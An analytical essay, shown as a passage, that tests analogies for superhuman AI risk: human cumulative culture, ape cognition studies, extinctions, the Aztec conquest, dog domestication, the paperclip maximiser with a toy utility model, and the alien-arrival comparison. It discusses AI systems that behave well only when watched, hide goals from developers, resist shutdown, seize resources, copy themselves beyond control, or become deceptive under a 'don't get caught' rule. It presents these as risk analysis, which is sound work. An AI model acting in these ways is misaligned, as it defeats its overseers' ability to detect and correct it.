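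The philosopher David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes further and doubts that general intelligence helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals with broad diets, and brain size doesn't appear on palaeontologists' lists of what helped. But surviving for a long time doesn't give a species control over others. Horseshoe crabs have never decided the fate of another species, and Klotz accepts that humans dominate the planet today.

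That leaves humans as the one clear case of a species whose mental abilities gave it control over most others. The forum post calls this a sample size of one. Whether we can learn anything about AI from it depends on what about humans gave them their power.

### Collective brains

In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men, by one count, into the rainforest of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. They ignored the advice of the Cuna, who lived there. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2023) recounts the expedition in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*. The men's fishhook broke, and they couldn't make another or copy the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used every day. They fired guns to signal to one another, but the high-pitched sound didn't carry through the trees as the Cuna's drums did. They ate a poisonous toad. Most of them stayed alive on palm nuts, whose acid dissolved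 their teeth. Six died, and a British survey party rescued the rest with Cuna canoes and guides.

Strain's men were experienced, motivated and cooperative, and they had human brains. Monkeys with much smaller brains were doing well in the same forest. Henrich concludes that human power comes mainly from cumulative culture, in which each generation learns a body of knowledge from the last, adds to it and passes it on. After enough generations, people have tools and practices that none of them could have invented alone, and they may not know why these work. Cooks in the Americas traditionally add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a deadly deficiency disease. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom.

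Henrich calls a population that learns in this way a "collective brain". Bigger and better-connected populations tend to innovate faster, and several people often make the same discovery at about the same time because the ideas it builds on are already circulating.

The Darien story shows that intelligence isn't enough without the right knowledge, not that intelligence contributes little. Learning from others is itself a mental ability, and howler monkeys wouldn't learn to build a canoe however long they watched the Cuna. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives individual intelligence a key role in cumulative culture, since people have to invent practices and choose which ones to copy. On this account, a whole population applying even fairly weak intelligence for generations can outdo any single genius.

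### Children against apes

If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, they should be better at everything. If they specialise in culture, they should first pull ahead in the skills needed to learn from other people. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The researchers chose that age because the children could talk but had not yet learned to read or gone to school.

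Every participant took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in all. Ten were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
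| Physical tasks overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones, as Henrich's account would predict. The gap in copying was very large.

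The primatologist Frans de Waal, with Boesch, Horner and a fourth colleague, argued in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008) that the social tasks were unfair to apes. A human ran all the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the children were shyer with the experimenter than the apes were, and that the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference. This reply answers part of the complaint, but one study is weak evidence.

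The tie on physical tasks is harder to interpret. Participants could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing makes different species look more alike. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on the tests as the apes. The tests may therefore miss real differences in general ability. The children also beat both apes on three of the four tasks about causes, which led Herrmann and colleagues to suggest that the human speciality may instead be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Toddlers also have most of their mental growth ahead of them. The experiment makes it likely that humans are specialised for learning from one another from an early age, but it can't show how much of an adult's advantage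 comes from culture and how much from a bigger brain.

### What AI gets from human culture

If Henrich is right, a superhuman AI cut off from human knowledge might be about as helpless as Strain's men. But today's language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of what people took thousands of years to work out. Commenters on the forum post add that a human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train, whereas an AI could copy itself in minutes. If one copy learns a skill, its developer can give it to all the others, more easily than humans have ever been able to share what they know.

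A difference in how fast two groups accumulate culture can matter a great deal. Every human society accumulates culture, and some have still conquered others. This weakens one commenter's objection, similar to Vinding's, that humans already accumulate culture and an AI could only do it faster.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses Henrich's work to argue that a system lacks part of what makes human civilisation intelligent unless it can inherit earlier knowledge and also reinterpret and extend it. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers put groups of language-model agents in a simulated world to see whether they would build a culture of their own. Some groups set up institutions, recorded norms and reused what earlier agents had made, but only when scarce resources, limits on the agents' abilities and shared artefacts reinforced one another. More intelligent agents weren't enough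 on their own, and societies in other conditions collapsed or stopped developing.

The cultural evidence also has a more optimistic reading. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a proposal by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that people should think of large models as a cultural technology, closer to the printing press or a market than to an intelligent agent. If AI stays like that, talk of a second species is a mistake. But Henrich's evidence is about where human power came from and can't establish what future AI will be like. The same work reports an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that machines already take part in every stage of cultural evolution by producing new ideas, passing ideas on and influencing which ones spread.

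The cultural objection therefore refutes the simple premise that a cleverer individual gains control. It does not refute a revised premise, that control goes to whoever is better at accumulating and using knowledge. People who feared AI because of the simple premise have little reason to fear it less if the revised one is true.

### Which animals survived humans

People reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago, and most of its largest animals had vanished by about 40,000 years ago. Mammoths and giant ground sloths disappeared from the Americas around the time people spread through the two continents. Australia and South America lost more than 80% of their genera of mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms, and North America lost around 70%. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside human hunters, lost only about a fifth.

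The climate was changing in the Americas too, and researchers still disagree about how much of the damage hunters did. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, which people settled in the 13th century, long after the last ice age ended. Within about 200 years they had wiped out all nine species of moa, a group of flightless birds.

A commenter on the forum post quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years and that the technologies that gave them significant power only began to accumulate a few thousand years ago. If hunters with stone tools helped wipe out Australia's large animals, Chapman dates the change much too late. Human power did come from accumulated knowledge, but people needed surprisingly little of it to destroy other species.

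The animals that disappeared were mostly large and slow to breed. Such animals can die out even under fairly light hunting because they can't replace their losses. Intelligence may add to the risk. Klotz cites research showing that mammals with larger brains are more likely to go extinct, since they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

Gorillas fit this pattern, with a female usually giving birth only once every four years or more. The four subspecies have nevertheless done very differently:

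- Western lowland gorillas numbered around 360,000 in 2013, but their numbers were falling by nearly 3% a year.
- Grauer's gorillas, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the 1990s to an estimated 3,800 by 2015. A later survey raised the estimate to 6,800.
- Cross River gorillas, on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon, number about 300.
- Mountain gorillas have increased. The Virunga population was down to about 250 in the early 1980s. Censuses between 2015 and 2018 counted 1,063 mountain gorillas in Virunga and Bwindi together.

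Mountain gorillas recovered because people guarded them, treated their injuries and earned money from gorilla tourism. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved them from "critically endangered" to "endangered". The gorillas didn't become more intelligent or powerful in those years. Their recovery is strong evidence for Russell's claim that their future depends on humans, and shows that a species under another's control can recover if the stronger species wants it to.

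Ants have thrived without human help. A 2022 estimate put their number at about 20 quadrillion, or 2.5 million for every person, and together they weigh more than all wild birds and mammals combined. People often drown and poison ants but have no use for most of what ants live on, and the survivors breed quickly. Hawking's example of a dam that floods an anthill is therefore a fair description of what happens to one colony, but a poor guide to how ants as a whole have fared.

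The comparison to ants probably shouldn't reassure people about superhuman AI, because humans breed slowly and use a lot of land and energy, and in those respects are much closer to gorillas. Humans do have an advantage over both gorillas and moa in living almost everywhere. Klotz reports that a wide geographic range is the most consistent predictor of which groups survive mass extinctions. But a wide range protects a species against disasters that spare some places, not against an opponent that deliberately searches everywhere.

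### The conquest of Mexico

Human history also offers analogies for superhuman AI. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. The story seems well suited to warnings about AI because a small group of newcomers defeated an empire of millions, but how well it works as a warning depends on why they won.

The Spaniards' steel, horses, guns and cannon made them formidable in a fight, but weren't enough on their own. The Spaniards had all of these in June 1520, when the people of Tenochtitlan drove them out of the city and killed hundreds of them.

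Their local allies saved the survivors, who retreated to Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had been fighting for decades. When Cortés came back in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers. Three centuries later, Strain also had guns but couldn't feed his men. Cortés had people around him who knew the country, including his interpreter, a woman named Malintzin.

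Smallpox arrived in 1520 with another Spanish expedition. It killed a large share of the city's population before the siege, including Cuitláhuac, the new emperor, who had ruled for about 80 days. It killed Tlaxcalans as well, but most Spaniards had been exposed to it in childhood. Technology then mattered more than it had the year before, because Cortés built 13 small warships and used them to control the lake around the city and cut off its food.

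Historians can't say how much each cause contributed, but superior intelligence wasn't one of them, since there is no reason to think that Spaniards were cleverer than Aztecs. The Spaniards had the accumulated technology of a whole continent and immunity to a disease that the Aztecs had never encountered. The conquest therefore only partly supports the revised premise about accumulated knowledge.

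The role of allies carries over to AI most easily. An AI without an army might still find people willing to help it, for money or against their own enemies. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons for joining Cortés, yet they helped bring about centuries of Spanish rule. Immunity carries over less well, since being unable to catch smallpox would give an AI an advantage only during an epidemic. The Spaniards also wanted gold and land, and whether an AI would want anything comparable is a separate question.

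### Miller's precedents

The economist James Miller tells the story differently in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay that matches thirteen risks from superhuman AI with cases from history and nature. Miller credits Cortés's victory to timing, alliances and "carefully calibrated terror and torture", and doesn't mention smallpox. Leaving it out makes the win look more like a triumph of strategy than it was. (Miller does mention disease in the account of Pizarro and the Incas.)

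The long section on takeovers covers the British in Australia, the Normans, the Bolsheviks, the East India Company and Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive of OpenAI within five days of being fired in 2023. For each risk, Miller describes a way AI could go wrong and then gives examples, picked because they fit, of something similar going wrong.

This method is good enough for Miller's stated purpose of showing that worries about AI resemble things that have really happened. One true case refutes the claim that a small group can never take over a large society. But the examples can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed, because Miller leaves out most of the failures. For example, Miller uses the European division of Africa as a precedent without mentioning that Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent. A reader commenting on the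 essay made the same complaint about biology and business, saying that most bodies keep most cancers in check and most companies do roughly what their shareholders want. Someone agreed in a reply that including successful defences would have made the article stronger.

Some of the cases also don't support the essay's argument. Miller introduces the takeovers by saying that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, but the list includes rats, rabbits and the brown tree snakes of Guam. It also includes Napoleon, who was defeated by a coalition, and Julius Caesar, who was stabbed by senators. Another reader traced the story of a Soviet factory that made enormous nails to meet its target to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. Miller wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, which is another reason to check each case before repeating it.

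### Dogs instead of gorillas

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich suggest comparing AI to animals that humans have bred, whereas the analogies so far treat it as a newcomer with abilities and goals of its own. They are answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so become selfish and power-seeking. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants leave more copies than others, and that offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks thinks competition between AI companies will meet all three conditions.

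Boudry and Friederich agree, but point out that dog breeding also meets these conditions. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. What selection produces depends on who does the selecting. Wild animals become selfish because selfishness helps them survive, but an AI system "survives" when a company keeps developing it and customers buy it. If those people want obedient systems, obedience will spread. This can happen even when companies compete. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines for crashes.

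The gorilla analogy implies that people will lose control to superhuman AI, because it would be more capable than people, as people are more capable than gorillas. The dog analogy implies the opposite, that AI will serve people, because people shape AI as they shaped dogs.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated AI could be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI. They also think domestication lasts only while humans control reproduction. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, they would have "gone feral", and Hendrycks's prediction would become plausible.

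Unlike a dog, which doesn't know that its behaviour decides whether it will have puppies, an AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and behave well only while they are watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, because a system would need to be selfish already to have a motive for hiding its selfishness. The reply works against Hendrycks, whose argument requires selection to create the selfishness, but less well against other accounts of the danger. The instrumental convergence argument is that a system with almost any goal its developers would reject has a reason to hide that goal, whether or not it cares about its own survival. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave that argument aside.

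The choice between the dog and gorilla analogies should depend on how much control people have over AI systems. Domestication is the better analogy as long as people decide which systems get copied, can detect the traits they want to remove, and can withdraw a system that turns out badly. Boudry and Friederich thought this described AI at the time of GPT-4, which did not produce its own successor by competing in the wild. The gorilla analogy becomes the better one to the extent that AI systems escape those controls, for instance by copying themselves or by recognising tests and behaving differently in them. This could happen to a single system without its developers noticing at the time.

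## The paperclip maximiser as a thought experiment

Instrumental convergence, the argument that Boudry and Friederich left aside, is best known from the story of the paperclip maximiser. The machine is imaginary, so we can't use biology or history to assess the story. Its value depends on whether it is coherent and which claims it bears on.

### Where the story came from

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips twice. The first example is in a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from people. Its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom's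 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the story to a much larger audience. That September, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reported that Bostrom wanted to expose flaws in how people picture superintelligent machines, which is as particularly clever maths nerds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the paperclips were his idea, though he has said they could have been Bostrom's. "As far as I know, it's me," he told the podcaster Sam Harris in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a transcript from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky mentioned a machine making endless paperclips in a mailing list post in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented the paper at a conference. But Bostrom must have written it some time earlier, so the dates don't settle who was first.

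### A careless order or a goal nobody chose

In the popular version, someone tells a machine to make paperclips and forgets to say when to stop. The machine follows the instruction, so the fault lies in the instruction itself. Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* describes the scenario as a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence".

Yudkowsky complains that he meant something else. He was answering people who thought that humans had no right to constrain things smarter than themselves, since whatever those smarter things created would be very worthwhile. He feared that an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled" utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips would happen to score highest. In this version, the developers want something sensible but don't know how to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep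 that goal. Nobody asks for paperclips, and Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone at Google would be foolish enough to give an AI that order.

The LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* calls the careless order a failure of outer alignment and Yudkowsky's version a failure of inner alignment. Thompson thinks a developer's control could fall short in the same two ways. The new name helps distinguish the two failures, because no customer would order squiggles.

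Yudkowsky's complaint is only half fair. People may have misread him, but Bostrom's paper does describe programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, so telling the story as a botched specification is close enough to Bostrom's version. The difference matters because better instructions would prevent a careless order but wouldn't help with a system that doesn't get its goals from its instructions.

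### Intelligence and goals

Both versions illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals (those it pursues for their own sake). Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

Yudkowsky has an argument for people who can't believe that a very intelligent machine would pursue something as pointless as making paperclips. He imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would also keep growing food and doing research, because both would help them make more. Their plans wouldn't depend on why they wanted the paperclips, so a machine that made paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans just as well.

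A philosopher might object that intelligence brings knowledge of right and wrong, and that anyone who fully grasps what is right will want to do it. Bostrom replies that the thesis could still hold, because a machine might be superb at planning and yet lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan his life brilliantly, for example by scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

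A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to keep that goal even after thinking about it, because it would expect a change of goal to result in fewer paperclips. In an exchange in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Keith Henson suggested that a mind making paperclips might consider what they are for, switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers and end up making magnetic media. But Henson's machine wants to keep documents together, not to make paperclips. Yudkowsky concedes that humans are different, since making a person smarter can change what that person values.

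### What one imagined machine can prove

Anyone can write down a legal game of chess in which Black gives checkmate on the second move. This refutes the claim that no game can end so quickly, even if nobody plays the game. But it doesn't show how often games end that way.

The paperclip maximiser refutes the claim that high intelligence *must* bring good goals, because one coherent description of an intelligent machine with a worthless goal is enough to do so. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* supports a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist as physical machines as well as in theory.

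The story can't refute a claim about what people will build. According to Harris, the physicist David Deutsch expects AIs to be something like humanity's children, with values continuous with ours. In Harris's account, Deutsch thinks a destructive AI is possible but very unlikely, because people would have to be very stupid to build one. Deutsch could accept the whole paperclip story and still think people are very unlikely to build such an AI.

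A footnote in Bostrom's 2012 paper explains that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that the book also relies on what "could be" the case. But Bostrom adds that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This engineering claim was more obvious in 2012, before developers trained AI systems on huge amounts of human writing.

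The story also illustrates instrumental convergence, but it can't prove it, because the thesis is about what many agents are likely to do and the story imagines only one. The means Bostrom lists as widely useful are staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to file them. The paperclip machine would resist being switched off for a similar reason. It would take people's resources, and even their bodies, because, as Yudkowsky puts it in *Paperclip maximizer*, people are "made of atoms it can use for something else".

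Bostrom adds that an agent may often find expansion not worthwhile if it lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or if its rivals are about as powerful as it is. Whether it would turn everything into paperclips therefore depends on its technology and its rivals as well as its goal.

### Dividing a hundred units

A small calculation shows how much depends on the goal itself. Suppose a machine controls 100 units of resources. It makes one paperclip from each of C units and leaves H units for everything else, including people, so C + H = 100. If it values only clips, its utility is

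U = C = 100 − H,

which is highest when H = 0. People get nothing, though the machine has nothing against them.

Now suppose the machine also cares a little about everything else:

U = C + w ln H = 100 − H + w ln H.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and w is the weight the machine puts on everything else. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first units left for people matter much more than later ones. Leaving slightly more loses one clip per unit and gains w/H per unit. The machine should therefore stop when w/H = 1, so H = w for any weight up to 100.

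| What the machine values | Units for clips | Units for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 100 | 0 |
| Clips and everything else, w = 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Clips and everything else, w = 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Clips and everything else, w = 50 | 50 | 50 |

A weight of 1 leaves people 1 unit in 100. If the 100 units are the Earth's farmland, most people starve, but people could live very well on 1% of everything a spacefaring machine can reach.

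This result depends heavily on the logarithm. Suppose instead that each unit left for everything else is always worth the same, so that U = C + wH. The machine then puts all its resources into whichever use is worth more per unit, so people get nothing if w = 0.99 and all 100 units if w = 1.01. The result also depends on what else the machine wants. A machine that wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other things will leave nothing for people if none of those things requires people to be alive and well.

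Limiting the number of clips does not solve the problem by itself either. Bostrom argues that a machine designed to make exactly 30 clips could never be quite certain it had succeeded, so it might use the 70 spare units of resources to check its work again and again. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the batch, and each unit spent on checks and repairs halves that chance. A machine with no other goal spends all 70 units, which brings the chance of a fault below one in a billion billion. If it values each unit left alone at just a millionth of the value of completing the order, it stops after 16 and leaves 54. Bostrom's argument allows for this, because the machine checks endlessly only if doing so sacrifices nothing else it values. Adding even a very slight concern for people to a limited goal can therefore completely change the result.

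### Would a real AI maximise anything?

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that nothing physical can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. Real systems are at best "pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about some outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace describes a spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end and, near the other, a thermostat that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Useful AI could be much less goal-directed than the second thermostat. An AI that works to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a capable executive but never think of building nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour.

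Grace acknowledges that there are pressures towards maximising. An AI that finds its own way to a goal saves its owner the work of planning, and an AI that notices its own inconsistencies may try to remove them. But owners also dislike unpleasant surprises, and employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Trying to remove inconsistencies may also achieve little. A system might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

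Goals can also be too short-term to justify a takeover. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to get better at chess. Even for long-term goals, a takeover may not be worth the effort. Grace would like some good romance and admits that owning the universe would help, but says taking it over is "super duper duper expensive and hard". It would presumably be easier for a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how much easier. The paperclip story depends on the assumption that it is easy enough.

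The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection, quoted in the 2014 reading-group post *Superintelligence 12*. He says that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Pinker means this to reassure, but it is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses as a reason to worry. Bostrom's supporters can answer that the paperclip maximiser has no wish to dominate anyone and would take over only because doing so helps it make paperclips. That is a good answer to Pinker, but it leaves Grace's question about cost open. We have to observe today's models to find out how closely they resemble a maximiser.

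### Understanding what people meant

A machine clever enough to turn the Earth into paperclips would surely understand that nobody wanted it to, and Bostrom agrees. But it could understand what people want without having the same goal. In one of his book's examples, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles. The AI understands that they meant something else, but its goal is to make them smile, not to do what they meant.

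This reply works much better for a goal nobody chose than for a careless order. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests telling the AI to make 10 paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argues that if the AI can't understand the part about not killing people, we have no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips". "Disturbing the world" is vaguer than "paperclip", but developers who can get an AI to aim at the meaning of one phrase have probably solved much of the problem for the other. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2003 that we ask the superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, so that unlucky wording would do less harm.

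An AI that tries to do what people mean is therefore unlikely to ruin the world by taking instructions too literally. But an AI with a goal of its own could use its understanding of people's wishes to look obedient. People still disagree about how hard it is to make an AI care about the right things. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build in. The paperclip story can't settle this, because it starts when the machine already has its goal.

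### Whether close is good enough

People who write about AI risk use "paperclips" broadly. According to a comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, the term covers any goal that "isn't very near the exact direction of human preference". By that standard, an AI that cares about people in a slightly wrong way is also a paperclip maximiser, but it isn't obvious that the future it would create would be worthless.

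Grace doubts that a small difference between an AI's values and human values would be disastrous. People's values already vary, and an AI within that range might do no worse than a human whose values differ somewhat from one's own. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, so that if an AI had every human value except a dislike of boredom, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators that learn from photographs include noses, and almost all the faces they make look normal.

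The hundred units show how both could be right. Suppose people would choose w = 50 and the machine learns w = 45. It leaves them 45 units instead of 50, which by their own standard makes them worse off by only about a quarter of one paperclip. If the machine learns w = 0, which is like forgetting the nose, people get nothing. If each unit is always worth the same, a small error that moves w from 1.01 to 0.99 also leaves them nothing.

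One weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator makes typical faces, whereas a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest, which may look nothing like the examples the AI learned from. LessWrong describes an AI that uses smiles as a measure of happiness and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Grace also accepts that training might accidentally produce an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

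Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern because enough of these uncertainties might turn out badly, but sees no way to show that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

### One machine or many

In the paperclip story, a single AI has a bad goal and nothing else is strong enough to stop it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects many AIs from competing companies instead. Hendrycks imagines a lab called OpenMind inventing human-level AI, giving it good values and dominating the market, but considers this outcome highly improbable. In this scenario, as in the paperclip story, everything depends on whether one developer gets one goal right, but here the developer succeeds.

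In Hendrycks's less optimistic story, companies give their AIs ordinary jobs, such as designing a car or planning a marketing campaign, along with rules such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes that rule to "don't get caught". Its AI has more options and does better, so competitors copy the rule. Eventually the most successful AIs are deceptive and power-seeking, although nobody asked for those traits and no AI has a goal as odd as making paperclips. Making one AI safe would prevent the paperclip disaster but not this one, because careful developers would lose business to careless ones. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding suggests that whether they would lose business depends on what customers and regulators reward.

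A world with many powerful agents might also be safer. Grace rewrites the case for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AIs, and most of it still fits. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and can do things no individual can. They cause serious problems, but people more or less keep them under control. One can answer that corporations consist of people, or aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over. Grace argues that the case for AI catastrophe then has to include those differences and show that they are large enough.

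If several AIs competed for the hundred units, none could decide the division alone. This would help people only if some of the AIs cared about them, or if people could defend their share.

### A stupid, literal and solitary machine

If someone expects a superhuman AI to behave well, the story justifies asking them for a reason other than the AI's intelligence. That reason might be how its developers trained it, or what prevents it from doing harm. The story doesn't justify any particular estimate of the danger.

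Its details can also mislead people. According to LessWrong, paperclips were an attractive example because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. But they also make the machine seem stupid, and people expect to outwit something stupid. Harris recalls the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson saying that he would unplug an AI that made too many paperclips, or shoot it with a shotgun. Yudkowsky observes that people who think of AI as lifeless and obedient readily believe that a machine would make paperclips for ever, but struggle to believe that it could become powerful. Such people may accept the orthogonality thesis without noticing that it is about something much more capable than the machine they imagine.

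The obedient machine also makes the problem look like one of wording, which is the part that an AI's understanding of language helps most to solve. And because there is only one machine, readers can easily overlook how competition affects its developers. A company could write excellent instructions, test its AI thoroughly and still lose its customers to a rival whose AI is allowed to break the law.

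## The alien-arrival and tool comparisons as arguments

The alien comparison begins decades before the machine exists, while people still have time to decide what to do, whereas the paperclip story begins after it has been built.

### A message from a superior civilisation

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls a 2013 talk in London in which he asked the audience to imagine a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would reach Earth in 30 to 50 years. He thought "pandemonium" wouldn't begin to describe the reaction, whereas he found the reaction to the prospect of superhuman AI underwhelming. He later turned the idea into a joke email exchange in which humanity sends the aliens an automatic out-of-office reply.

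The comparison reached many more readers on 1 May 2014, when The Independent published the article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. With the science-fiction film *Transcendence* in cinemas, the four scientists warned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as fiction. They pointed out that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to perform more advanced computations than a human brain does, and mentioned Irving Good's 1965 idea that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design. Neither point involves aliens, who appear only at the end of the article to show how odd it would be to wait. The alien comparison therefore tests whether readers are consistent, and is not evidence that superhuman AI is coming. Anyone who would prepare for the aliens should either prepare for AI too or name a difference that makes waiting sensible.

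The historian Yuval Noah Harari also uses the alien comparison, but to make a different claim. He suggests reading "AI" as "alien intelligence" because these systems make decisions and come up with ideas in ways that are not human.

The claim that we should prepare for superhuman AI is independent of the claim that its mind will be strange. The Aztecs had good reason to prepare for Cortés, although his mind was as human as theirs. Octopuses have very strange minds, but governments don't need to prepare for them.

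### Does the case for preparing carry over?

The aliens have announced their visit, but superhuman AI has no announced date and is not guaranteed to exist, which makes preparing for it less valuable. Preparing for AI is more valuable in another way, because people can do much more about machines they design themselves than about visitors who can already cross interstellar space. Thirty years of preparation for those visitors would probably achieve very little.

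Uncertainty about whether superhuman AI will arrive isn't enough to justify waiting to prepare for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aliens are certain to come, but 30 years of work would reduce the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Superhuman AI has just a 60% chance of arriving in that time, but the same work would reduce the chance of disaster by five points if it did. Preparing for AI then removes 0.6 × 5 = 3 points of risk, three times as much as preparing for the aliens. Preparing for the aliens would reduce risk more only if the chance of AI arriving were below 20%.

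Some people compare worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas people are already putting huge scientific and technical resources into making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without thinking about what anyone would breathe there.

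The computer scientist Michael Littman made a better objection in a 2015 interview. He approved of raising awareness and exploring possibilities, but thought that proposing specific safeguards was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This would be a very good objection to designing defences against aliens, since nobody could examine one before it landed. It is weaker against AI because researchers can test safeguards on existing systems, and it gets weaker as those systems improve. It still applies to any safeguard that depends on details of a superhuman system that nobody has built.

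### An event that people cause

Companies decide when to train an AI system, and they need money, chips and electricity to do it, all of which governments can regulate. The aliens, unlike AI, choose when they arrive, come from outside and arrive fully formed.

People can call off the training of an AI system, or allow it only under certain conditions. Someone who pictures AI as an alien fleet already on its way, which nobody on Earth can call off, may wrongly conclude that the only choice left is how to receive it.

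The alien-arrival comparison is less misleading for a single company. If one company stops, its rivals may carry on, so its managers may see superhuman AI as something that will happen whatever they do. When every company reasons this way, together they bring about the event that each considers outside its control. A law or treaty binding them all could change the outcome, whereas no agreement among humans would change the aliens' plans.

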